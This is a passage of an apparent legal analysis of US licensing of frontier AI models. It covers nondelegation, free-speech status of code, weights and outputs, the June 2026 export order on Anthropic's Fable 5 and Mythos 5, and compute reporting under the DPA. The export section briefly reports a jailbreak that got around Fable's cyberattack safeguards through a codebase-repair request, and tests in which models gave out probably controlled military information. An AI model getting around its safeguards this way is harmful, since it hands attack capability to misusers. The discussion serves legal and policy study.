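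Justice Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, thought the statute failed even this test. All nine justices agreed that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power, and he considered taxation one of the greatest powers. The companies' share had risen from under 4 percent in 1998 to nearly 37 percent without any change in the statute. The FCC had long said that it had to consider every criterion for a service, but that a service did not have to meet them all.

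Kagan avoided this difficulty by treating the criteria as mandatory, which Gorsuch called rewriting the law. Gorsuch's reading fits the text better, because Congress told the FCC only to "consider the extent to which" a service met the criteria. But the majority's approach suggests that a court with doubts about a vague standard in an AI statute might read it narrowly and uphold it. The licensing system would then remain in place, though the official running it would have less power.

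### Whether "unacceptable risk to national security" would pass

Suppose Congress let the Secretary of Commerce refuse an AI license if he found that the model posed "an unacceptable risk to national security", and did not explain what that meant.

The government could point out that this phrase gives more guidance than Congress provided in either of the 1935 cases. It states a goal and rules out some reasons for refusing a license, such as protecting a favored company from competition. It also resembles the air quality standard, under which officials must decide how much protection public health requires.

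Some early history would also support the government. In a concurring opinion, Justice Kavanaugh listed broad delegations from the first years of the republic. In 1790 Congress let officials license "any proper person" to trade with Indian tribes, and in 1794 it let the President impose embargoes whenever he thought "the public safety shall so require". Kavanaugh added that the limit on delegation plays an "even more limited role" in national security and foreign policy.

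A challenger would reply that the early examples concerned dealings with other nations and that, as Gorsuch noted, the embargo power applied only while Congress was in recess. A license to train a model for American customers has less to do with foreign affairs.

The challenger's best argument is probably that no tradition of AI licensing gives "unacceptable risk" a meaning, as broadcasting's did for "public interest." Gorsuch explained that "public interest" had a usable meaning in broadcasting, where the government had to divide a limited number of channels, but that the Court had found the same words inadequate as a guide to raising revenue. Judges also ask whether Congress has said enough for the courts and the public to tell if an agency has obeyed. Courts can at least compare an air quality standard with medical evidence about a pollutant. It would be harder to show that the Secretary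 had wrongly found a risk unacceptable, because he would be the one deciding how much risk to accept.

According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, lower courts will probably develop the two ideas behind this argument, that context matters and that broader power requires more guidance. The Cato Institute's *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine* argues that none of the Court's precedents prevents it from striking down another statute.

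The standard would probably still survive. The three dissenters in Consumers' Research would need two more votes to strike it down, and even Gorsuch accepts that delegation raises fewer problems in foreign affairs. Congress could reduce the risk by giving the power to the Secretary, whom the President can dismiss, rather than to an independent commission. Kavanaugh thinks broad delegations to independent agencies raise a separate and serious constitutional problem.

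### When the government may license expression

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids a communication before it takes place. Courts distrust these orders more than later punishment, because the public never gets to hear what the government has stopped. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

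The government has occasionally met this burden. In 1979 a trial judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

Requiring a license to speak is also a prior restraint, but courts allow some licensing if the rules protect applicants. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a theater owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the censors could hold up a film with no assurance of a prompt court ruling. The Court held that censors must, within a short, fixed time, either license a film or go to court to stop it.

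In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), an Ohio city had given its mayor almost unlimited discretion to refuse newspapers permits for vending racks on public sidewalks. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional whether or not he had abused the power. A newspaper that needed the mayor's permission every year might soften its coverage of him, and nobody could prove that the permit was the reason. The publisher could therefore sue without first applying for a permit.

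The cases on licensing speech require definite standards, a quick decision and access to a court. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher 2025), a study of the legal obstacles to licensing frontier models, adds that the government must justify a refusal. That is clearly true of film censorship but less certain for ordinary business licenses, because in a 1990 case about adult businesses in Dallas, three justices wrote that the city did not have to do so.

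The rules are looser for permits that have nothing to do with what the applicant wants to say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require Freedman's procedures for permits to hold large events in parks. Mark and Scher conclude that such permits need no procedural safeguards, which goes slightly too far because the Court still required adequate standards and effective court review.

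### Source code

These rules apply to an AI license only if it restricts speech. The answer could differ for the source code that engineers write, the weights that training produces, and the text that the model generates.

The law is most developed for source code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government required him to get an export license before publishing it. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein in 1999, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government settled before they could rule, according to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein,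 2024). The opinion is influential but has no legal force.

Two other appeals courts reached similar conclusions. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech. It still upheld an order against distributing the program, because the order was aimed at what the program did to DVDs and any effect on the exchange of ideas was incidental.

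The most recent appeals ruling gives programmers less protection. New Jersey had made it a crime to give computer files for 3D-printing a firearm to anyone without a gun manufacturer's license, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, sued. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit accepted that code can be speech but found that the company had not alleged enough facts to show that its own code was expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026).

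The court refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In an August petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) argued that the appeals courts now disagree, and asked whether communicative code is protected automatically or only with further signs that it is expressive.

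Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms for training and running models, because engineers write them in readable languages and discuss them with each other. This fits Bernstein and Junger, and perhaps also the Third Circuit's ruling if a developer can show that engineers do read and discuss the code. But a right to publish a program may not include a right to run it. Bernstein wanted to share Snuffle with other cryptographers. A training license would let a developer publish its training code but require permission to run it on thousands of chips.

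### Model weights

Rozenshtein argues that weights are generally not speech. A typical model has billions of them, and even an expert cannot understand them by reading them. Their main use is to control what a computer does.

Rozenshtein argues that model weights do not count as speech merely because a researcher can learn about a model by studying them. He borrows a comparison from the law professor Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech. Otherwise almost any object or act would count as speech, including a bank robbery that taught someone how to rob a bank.

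Mark and Scher also conclude that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights. They compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a machine executes, and say that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in Bernstein. This overstates the precedent. Rozenshtein explains that the panel expressly declined to rule on object code, and the court later withdrew the opinion.

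Rozenshtein was answering a 2024 comment to the government in which the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla took the opposite view. They warned that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". The Abundance Institute likewise argued in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

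Unreadability alone is not a convincing reason to deny model weights protection. A digital recording of a song is also a list of numbers that nobody can read, but a ban on distributing it would restrict music. Rozenshtein concedes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game just because the machine code on the disc is not speech, since players have a right to what the code produces. He accepts that limits on weights might violate users' rights in the same way if they kept people from using a model.

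He replies that most people use models over the internet and do not need the weights. That is a good defense of limits on publishing weights, at least while similar models remain available online, but it would not help the government defend an order that also cut off online access. The dispute about weights therefore depends partly on whether people have a right to a model's outputs.

### Outputs and the people who use them

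*Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that a model's outputs are not speech because the model does not intend to communicate anything, and that users therefore cannot claim a free-speech right to receive them.

Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, disagrees on both points. He argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. This has some support in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court protected people's right to receive foreign political propaganda without first having to request it from the post office. But people had written that propaganda, so the case does not settle whether a listener's right can exist without a human speaker.

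Barthold also counts the developer as a human speaker, because the developer chooses the training data and decides what the model should refuse to do. He compares these choices to the editorial judgment that the Supreme Court discussed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media companies selecting and arranging users' posts. The comparison works better when a developer deliberately shapes a model's answers on some subject than when the model gives an answer that nobody at the company chose or expected. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett suggested that a company's claim might be weaker if it left such decisions to an AI system.

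Mark and Scher take a middle position. They think a model has no speech rights of its own, but a person who uses one to express something keeps the protection he would otherwise have. If a campaigner asks a model to draft a leaflet and then hands it out, the leaflet is his speech, even if the model chose most of the words. This seems the safest of the three positions because it does not depend on what a model is or intends. It doesn't fully cover a user who asks a question to learn something, or an AI agent that acts for hours without instructions.

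Even under the middle position, if people use a model to write and learn, an access license that cuts them off burdens their speech to some extent, whoever owns the weights. Users have begun to sue over lost access. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in June 2026, though the passage of its complaint quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) relies on a "contractual right and license" to use the model.

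### How hard the government's case would be

If an AI license does restrict speech, the government can still defend it. A court would first decide whether the restriction depends on the content of the speech. A content-based restriction must pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Other restrictions face intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important interest and a reasonably close fit.

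*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) also relies on Moody and favors strict scrutiny, the harder test. Mark and Scher think a court could apply either test. A rule about securing weights against theft doesn't concern what a model says, but a test of whether the model will explain how to make a biological weapon does, because the examiner has to read the answers. Critics could add that training a model to pass such a test might change its answers on unrelated subjects, including politics.

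Mark and Scher believe the government could satisfy even strict scrutiny. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid training terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher compare such training to releasing a dangerous open model, which would also give violent groups a useful resource.

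The case does help the government show that preventing future attacks is a compelling interest, but it helps less in showing that a restriction is tailored to that interest. Congress had forbidden help given to, or coordinated with, groups the government had named, and the Court stressed that people could still speak independently on the same subjects. A developer that publishes its weights offers them to everyone, and nearly all the people it reaches have nothing to do with terrorism. The government would need evidence about what the particular model could do.

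### Where the two limits meet

Both limits require a standard, but for different reasons. The limit on delegation keeps Congress from giving away its power to make laws, so a broad statement of policy is usually enough. The First Amendment protects applicants from officials who dislike their views. A vague standard weakens that protection, even if Congress chose it deliberately, because an official can reject an applicant for his views and cite the standard as the reason.

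Similar words can therefore pass one test and fail the other. In *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969), an ordinance let the city refuse a parade permit if the public "welfare", "safety" or "convenience" required it, among other grounds. The Court had accepted similar words, "public interest, convenience, or necessity", for radio licenses, but it held that a permit for a march needed "narrow, objective, and definite standards". Radio was different because there were too few channels for everyone who wanted to broadcast, so the government had to choose who could. One company's AI model does not use up a channel that another company needs.

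"Unacceptable risk to national security" would probably fail in the same way if a court treated the license as one for speech. The Ninth Circuit panel considered a very similar standard in Bernstein. Officials could refuse to license encryption code if exporting it was inconsistent with "national security and foreign policy interests", and the panel thought this hardly restrained them. The withdrawn opinion binds nobody, but its reasoning follows directly from Lakewood. Invoking national security also helps the government less in speech cases than in delegation cases, as the Pentagon Papers case showed.

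The kind of license matters as much as its wording. In Lakewood, the Court distinguished permits for newspaper racks from building permits, which officials can rarely use to censor anyone. A license to own a large data center is close to a building permit. A license to train a model is probably also closer to a building permit than to a newspaper rack permit, as long as the official looks only at security and compute. A license to release a model is legally riskier for the government, particularly if the official examines the model's output.

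Suppose the Secretary refused to license the release of a model that often criticized the government's foreign policy, and gave "unacceptable risk to national security" as his only reason. The developer would probably lose if it argued that Congress had delegated too much power, but it would have a much better chance under the First Amendment. If the court agreed that the license restricted speech, the developer would not have to prove that the Secretary refused because of the criticism. The standard would be invalid because it would let him hide that motive so easily.

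## Export licenses for AI models: the June 2026 order to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of its most powerful model, Mythos 5, with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. It had released Mythos 5 only to a limited group. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a license before letting foreigners use either model. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order is the closest modern counterpart to Hoover's radio licenses.

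### From the order to its withdrawal

Lutnick required a license to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement included deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to that person's country. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

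ECRA, the main export control statute, defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups, according to the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021). A Canadian engineer in Seattle could therefore use Fable with a green card but not with an ordinary work visa. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and had no quick way to sort its users by this definition, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

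Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, but did not mention Fable 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the partners as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Customers regained access to Fable the next day.

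### The two accounts of the jailbreak

The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials about the model on June 11 and 12, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic and the government disagree about what the jailbreak made possible and about what happened next.

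David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, which Rozenshtein summarizes, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", and administration officials said the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

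Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. Anthropic added that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release and that no tester had found a jailbreak that worked broadly. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked Anthropic to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The source also said Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

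The two descriptions of the jailbreak may be compatible. A technique that found only minor flaws in one codebase might find serious ones in another, which would worry a security official even if the demonstration was unimpressive. The accounts of Anthropic's response are harder to reconcile, because they differ on whether the company refused a request.

### How export licensing works

ECRA directs the President to control the export of "items", which it defines as commodities, software and technology. BIS does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It keeps a list of controlled items, and whether a company needs a license to export one usually depends on the item's destination, recipient and intended use.

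An exporter may also need a license for items that are not on the list, for example if it knows that the buyer works for a hostile military. If the exporter doesn't know, BIS can send it an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a license for the exports named in the letter. BIS does not have to publish a rule or invite comments first. It has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, often before publishing wider restrictions, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains.

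Congress gave the Secretary much clearer licensing powers in ECRA than it gave Hoover's department in 1912. He may require licenses, impose conditions on them, and suspend or revoke them. An ECRA license is a screening license, because Congress plainly expected him to refuse some applications. For emerging technologies, he must consider intelligence about any threat the export would pose.

Anthropic therefore could not have asked, as Intercity did, for a writ of mandamus ordering Lutnick to grant it a license. It would have had to argue that it didn't need a license because letting people use a model over the internet is not an export that ECRA covers.

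On June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "at least facially plausible". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after the letter was published, called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The two views are closer than these phrases suggest, because Rozenshtein also thought it "far from clear" that using a model remotely is an export. His view was more favorable partly because he considered narrower orders Lutnick might have issued, aimed at the model's weights or at dangerous outputs.

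| What the government might control | What the foreign person gets | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model itself | Weights may be software rather than "technology" |
| Access | The ability to ask the model questions | The model never leaves the company's servers |
| Outputs | Particular answers | Most answers contain nothing that export law controls |

### Whether a model is technology

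Under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), technology includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". Rozenshtein thinks model weights fit the export laws best, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put some weights on the control list. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

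If weights are technology, Anthropic would need a license to let its foreign employees handle them, even in San Francisco. Rozenshtein warns that this requirement could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government and, over time, make it hard for American AI companies to hire foreign talent.

But weights could also be software. That would hardly matter if a company sends them abroad, because software is an item too, but it would matter a great deal for deemed exports inside the United States, which Congress limited to "technology or source code". BIS's rules exclude object code, the form of software that machines run, from deemed exports, and Mark and Scher have compared weights to object code. That comparison would help the government in a free-speech case, but it would be awkward for the government to argue in one court that weights are like object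 code and deny it in another.

Lutnick named the models in his letter, not their weights. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and that Lutnick did not identify any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but the word presumably refers to things like engineering models.

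The government could have named hacking tools as the item, because export law controls some equipment and software for cyberattacks. That argument would be stronger if the jailbreak gave users abilities that no other public model had. Anthropic disputes that it did, saying GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. If so, Fable was hardly "necessary" for finding them.

### Whether remote use is an export

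When someone in Toronto uses Fable, they send a question to Anthropic's servers and get an answer back, but the weights stay on the servers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

ECRA's definition of export covers sending an item out of the country "in any manner", and releasing or transferring technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Anthropic sends answers out of the country but not the model. The government could point out that Congress wrote that export "includes" these two cases, which may leave room for others. It could add that Congress told the President to prevent unauthorized transfers of technology to foreigners at home and abroad. But a transfer normally leaves the recipient with something he did not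 have before, and after Anthropic disabled Fable, the user in Toronto had only the answers he had already received.

BIS had taken the narrower view for years. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown says that the industry relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on BIS's website when Lutnick issued his order. In a 2016 rule, quoted in Harvard Law Review, BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

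These opinions would carry a lot of weight in court, though they are not binding and an agency may change its position. After Loper Bright, judges may respect a reading that officials have held consistently, and here the consistent reading favors Anthropic. The opinions are much like the Attorney General's 1912 advice, which Van Orsdel quoted against Hoover.

The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek copied its models' abilities this way. If enough access lets a rival rebuild much of the model, the government could argue that access amounts to release.

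The Harvard Law Review answers that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, and BIS does not treat the release of object code in the United States as a deemed export. The analogy works well for the deemed-export part of the order, but it doesn't extend to customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. More generally, the distillation argument applies only to customers who ask an enormous number of questions. It might justify a license for foreign companies that do so, but not for a tourist who wants help with a menu.

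Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic's model might fall outside the EAR altogether, under an exclusion for software that a company has already distributed widely. This argument is in tension with Anthropic's stronger one, because if using Fable reveals nothing of the model, Anthropic had not distributed the model to anyone, however many customers it had. Anthropic is allowed to argue both points in the alternative, but a judge would be unlikely to accept both.

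### Whether the answers are exports

The government would have a stronger legal case if it treated the model's answers as the exports. The law defines controlled technology by what the information is about, regardless of who or what produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that if a model gives a foreign user a controlled design for a radar component, the company running the model has exported it. The company could be liable in civil cases even if the user had jailbroken the model, because civil liability does not require fault.

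The article reports that the Law Reform Institute tested models from four American developers. Working with an expert on the separate export rules for weapons, the institute asked the models straightforward questions about several kinds of military equipment. Every model produced information in at least one category that those rules would probably control. Nobody built the equipment to check whether the answers were right, so the test doesn't show how useful the information would be.

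An exclusion for published information would cover many answers, since models learn largely from public text. It would not cover all of them, because a model can combine scattered facts into something new, and an answer sent to one user is not a publication.

This theory's main weakness as a defense of Lutnick's order is that it covers only some answers. It would let BIS require a license before Fable gave a foreigner code for a controlled hacking tool, but not before it translated a poem for him. Rozenshtein says the government would have to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The central issue would then be the quality of the filters, which is also what the two sides disagreed about in June. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter did not mention outputs, and that answers the model has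 not yet given are only potentially available, which BIS had said was not enough to count as a release.

### Whether a rule on military intelligence can apply worldwide

Even if using a model is an export, Lutnick needed a rule that required a license for it. The first one he cited was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets BIS send an "is informed" letter about "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that they will serve military intelligence in certain countries. The countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and those on two other lists, such as Iran and North Korea.

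Part of the rule fits the government's concern well. It covers all items subject to the EAR, even those not on the control list, and the named countries' military-intelligence organizations wherever they are. It also covers the risk that an item sold to a harmless buyer will be diverted to a dangerous one. An officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, could open an account in Paris under a false name. If Anthropic could not tell him from its French customers, the government could argue that every foreign account carried some risk.

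That is probably the best explanation for a worldwide order, but it doesn't explain why Lutnick based the order on citizenship. The same officer could pretend to be an American in Ohio. An order that exempted Americans would have stopped him only if Anthropic could check identities, and in that case there would have been less reason to cut off genuine customers in France.

The rule's wording also suggests a narrower scope, since "specific exports" is a strange description of all exports of a product to everyone outside the United States and many people inside it. BIS must review applications under the rule with a presumption of denial, which makes sense for a sale to the GRU but would have applied equally to a hospital in Toronto. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but says a requirement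 covering every foreign person, regardless of country or use, is "without precedent".

Commerce had another power that would have avoided the dispute about exports. ECRA lets the President control the activities of Americans relating to foreign military intelligence services, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) extended its rules to cover such activities. BIS could probably forbid Anthropic from serving the GRU under this power, whether or not the service counted as an export. But the power would not justify cutting off customers with no connection to military intelligence.

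### The power over emerging technology

Lutnick's second authority, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, has no list of countries. It is part of ECRA and requires the Secretary to control the export of emerging and foundational technologies. He may use "interim controls", such as "informing a person that a license is required for export", according to the text on FindLaw, which almost exactly describes an "is informed" letter. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

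However, it covers only "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires the President to lead a regular process in which several departments identify technologies essential to national security. The departments must consider how the technology is developing abroad and how controls would affect its development at home. The process must also "include a notice and comment period" for the public.

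In a June 18 letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process. The requirement exists, though they cited the wrong paragraph of the statute for it.

Kessler testified in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because an "is informed" letter does not require sign-off from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review license applications. This answer is reasonable for section 744.22, which lets BIS send a letter on its own finding of risk, but weak for section 4817, where the question is whether anyone had first identified the technology.

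Interim controls would be useful even if officials had to finish a slow public process before using them, because BIS may need months more to write a detailed rule, and a letter could protect the technology in the meantime. The government could argue that requiring the process first would make interim controls pointless, but this reading gives "interim" a purpose without ignoring "identified". Unless the government can show that an earlier process had identified models like these, section 4817 probably did not authorize the order.

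Section 744.22 lets BIS act within hours, but only against the risk of use by certain countries' military intelligence. Section 4817 can support broader controls but requires a public process first. Lutnick needed broad controls quickly, and citing both sections does not remove the limits on either.

Section 4817 has two further limits that would help a challenger. In choosing how strict a control to impose, the Secretary must consider the technology's likely uses and users, and the lists of countries to which the United States restricts exports. The order applies the same rule to Canada and North Korea, which suggests that he did not. He also may not control technology described in section 1702(b), the part of IEEPA that protects informational materials and that helped defeat the first TikTok ban. Harvard Law Review treats this protection as a limit that IEEPA has and the EAR lacks. That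 is too broad, because Congress included the protection in section 4817, the power that Lutnick used. It is unsettled whether an AI model counts as informational material, and an Anthropic customer has raised the question in a lawsuit over the order.

Congress stated in ECRA that officials should use export controls "only to the extent necessary" and after full consideration of the effect on the economy. The system must also be "transparent, predictable, and timely", which does not fit well with a secret letter that removed a widely used product within hours. But the same part of the statute also helps the government, because one purpose it lists is to keep items from people who want to disrupt critical infrastructure. That purpose is closer to the reported concern about Fable than military intelligence is, and would have been a more natural reason for Lutnick to give.

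### What the remote-access bill implies

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. Rozenshtein says the House thought the bill was necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered software used over the internet.

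The inference is fair but weak. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt, and BIS's three advisory opinions gave them good reason to doubt. The view of one house in 2026 is also poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The bill is better evidence that the House did not take for granted that existing law covered remote access. That would help a challenger if a court applied the major questions doctrine, much as the failed climate bills helped the challengers in the coal case.

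Passing the bill would not have fixed every defect in the order. It would let BIS regulate remote access to items already subject to the EAR, so the government would still have to show that a model is such an item. BIS would also need a reason for requiring a license from customers in friendly countries.

IEEPA is another possible basis because it covers transactions as well as exports. Treasury sanctions on Russia under IEEPA already forbid some cloud services. But the President would need a declared emergency that fits the threat. Harvard Law Review finds an existing emergency declaration on foreign threats to communications technology a poor match, because the President designed it to control imports. The protection for informational materials would apply here too.

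### How the order compares with Hoover's licenses

The legal question has shifted from what an official may do with a license to which activities need one. Hoover's statute clearly covered radio stations, but it did not let him refuse them licenses or punish them for ignoring his conditions. Lutnick had those powers over exports, but it was doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything.

For that reason Zenith is the more useful precedent for Anthropic. If the company had kept serving customers in Toronto and been charged with exporting Fable without a license, prosecutors would have had to show that answering a question over the internet was plainly an export, even though BIS was advising the opposite on its own website. Wilkerson's reasoning, that an official cannot make something a crime if Congress has not, would apply with little change.

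Anthropic disabled the models within hours, even though it thought the order unjustified, and did not test the government's legal claim as Zenith had. A doubtful legal claim can be very effective when a company has too much to lose by testing it. Zenith had risked only modest fines and one transmitter, while Anthropic had filed for a stock offering, was valued at more than $900 billion, and depended on the government's goodwill for later releases.

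The end of the dispute also resembles Hoover's practice of relying on agreements with broadcasters for restrictions that he could not clearly impose. In his letter of June 26, Lutnick noted that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He dropped the last controls after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

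Davis's objection to those agreements, that a private company cannot enlarge an official's authority by consenting, also applies here. ECRA lets the Secretary attach conditions to a license, but Lutnick withdrew the license requirement instead of issuing Anthropic a license. If the company broke its commitments, it would not be violating a license, and Lutnick's obvious response would be another letter, open to the same legal doubts as the first.

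Kessler suggested in July that he was willing to use such letters again. When asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He also expected more rules on frontier models. For such rules, Mayer Brown had proposed that BIS publish the technical features that concern it and add models with those features to a temporary category on the control list, so that developers could tell in advance whether they needed a license.

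The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved away from licensing models in its next major AI rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule, issued in November 2026, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced controls on model weights. It restricts remote use of advanced chips by requiring licenses for the chips themselves, which have to be shipped across a border.

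## Registering compute under existing statutes

The House committee that wrote of an "enumeration" of radio stations in 1912 meant something like a register. A register of compute would likewise count large data centers or training runs without giving the government power to refuse them.

Export law, which Lutnick relied on in June, doesn't help much with this, because a company that trains a model in Texas for American customers generally exports nothing. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, which surveys eleven possible legal bases for tracking and licensing AI, puts the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) first. The DPA lets the President direct and survey industry for national defense. The table shows what each main candidate lets the government do about compute inside the United States.

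| Authority | Demand reports | Require or refuse a license | Attach conditions | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, section 705 (information) | Yes | No | No | Only for failing to report |
| DPA, Title I (priorities and allocations) | No | Not expressly, but it can direct scarce chips to other users | On what it allocates | For disobeying an order |
| IEEPA | Foreign dealings only | Foreign dealings only | Foreign dealings only | Foreign dealings only |
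| Communications Act, section 606(c) (emergencies) | No | No | No | No |
| ECRA | Exports only | Exports only | Exports only | Exports only |

### What section 705 allows

Section 705 of the DPA lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He may require reports, make companies keep records, and inspect their premises. The main limit, which Mehra (2025) quotes in *Executive Orders on AI*, is that he may demand only what he considers "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the DPA. He may also collect information for studies of whether American industry could support the national defense. Willfully ignoring a demand is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

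Section 705 supports a register much more clearly than the law supported Hoover's refusal of licenses. But it contains nothing about permission, so a company that answers fully has complied, whatever its answers reveal.

A 2012 executive order delegated the power to the Commerce Department, where BIS has mostly used it to survey particular industries. According to the Institute for Law & AI, BIS last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

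### Executive Order 14110

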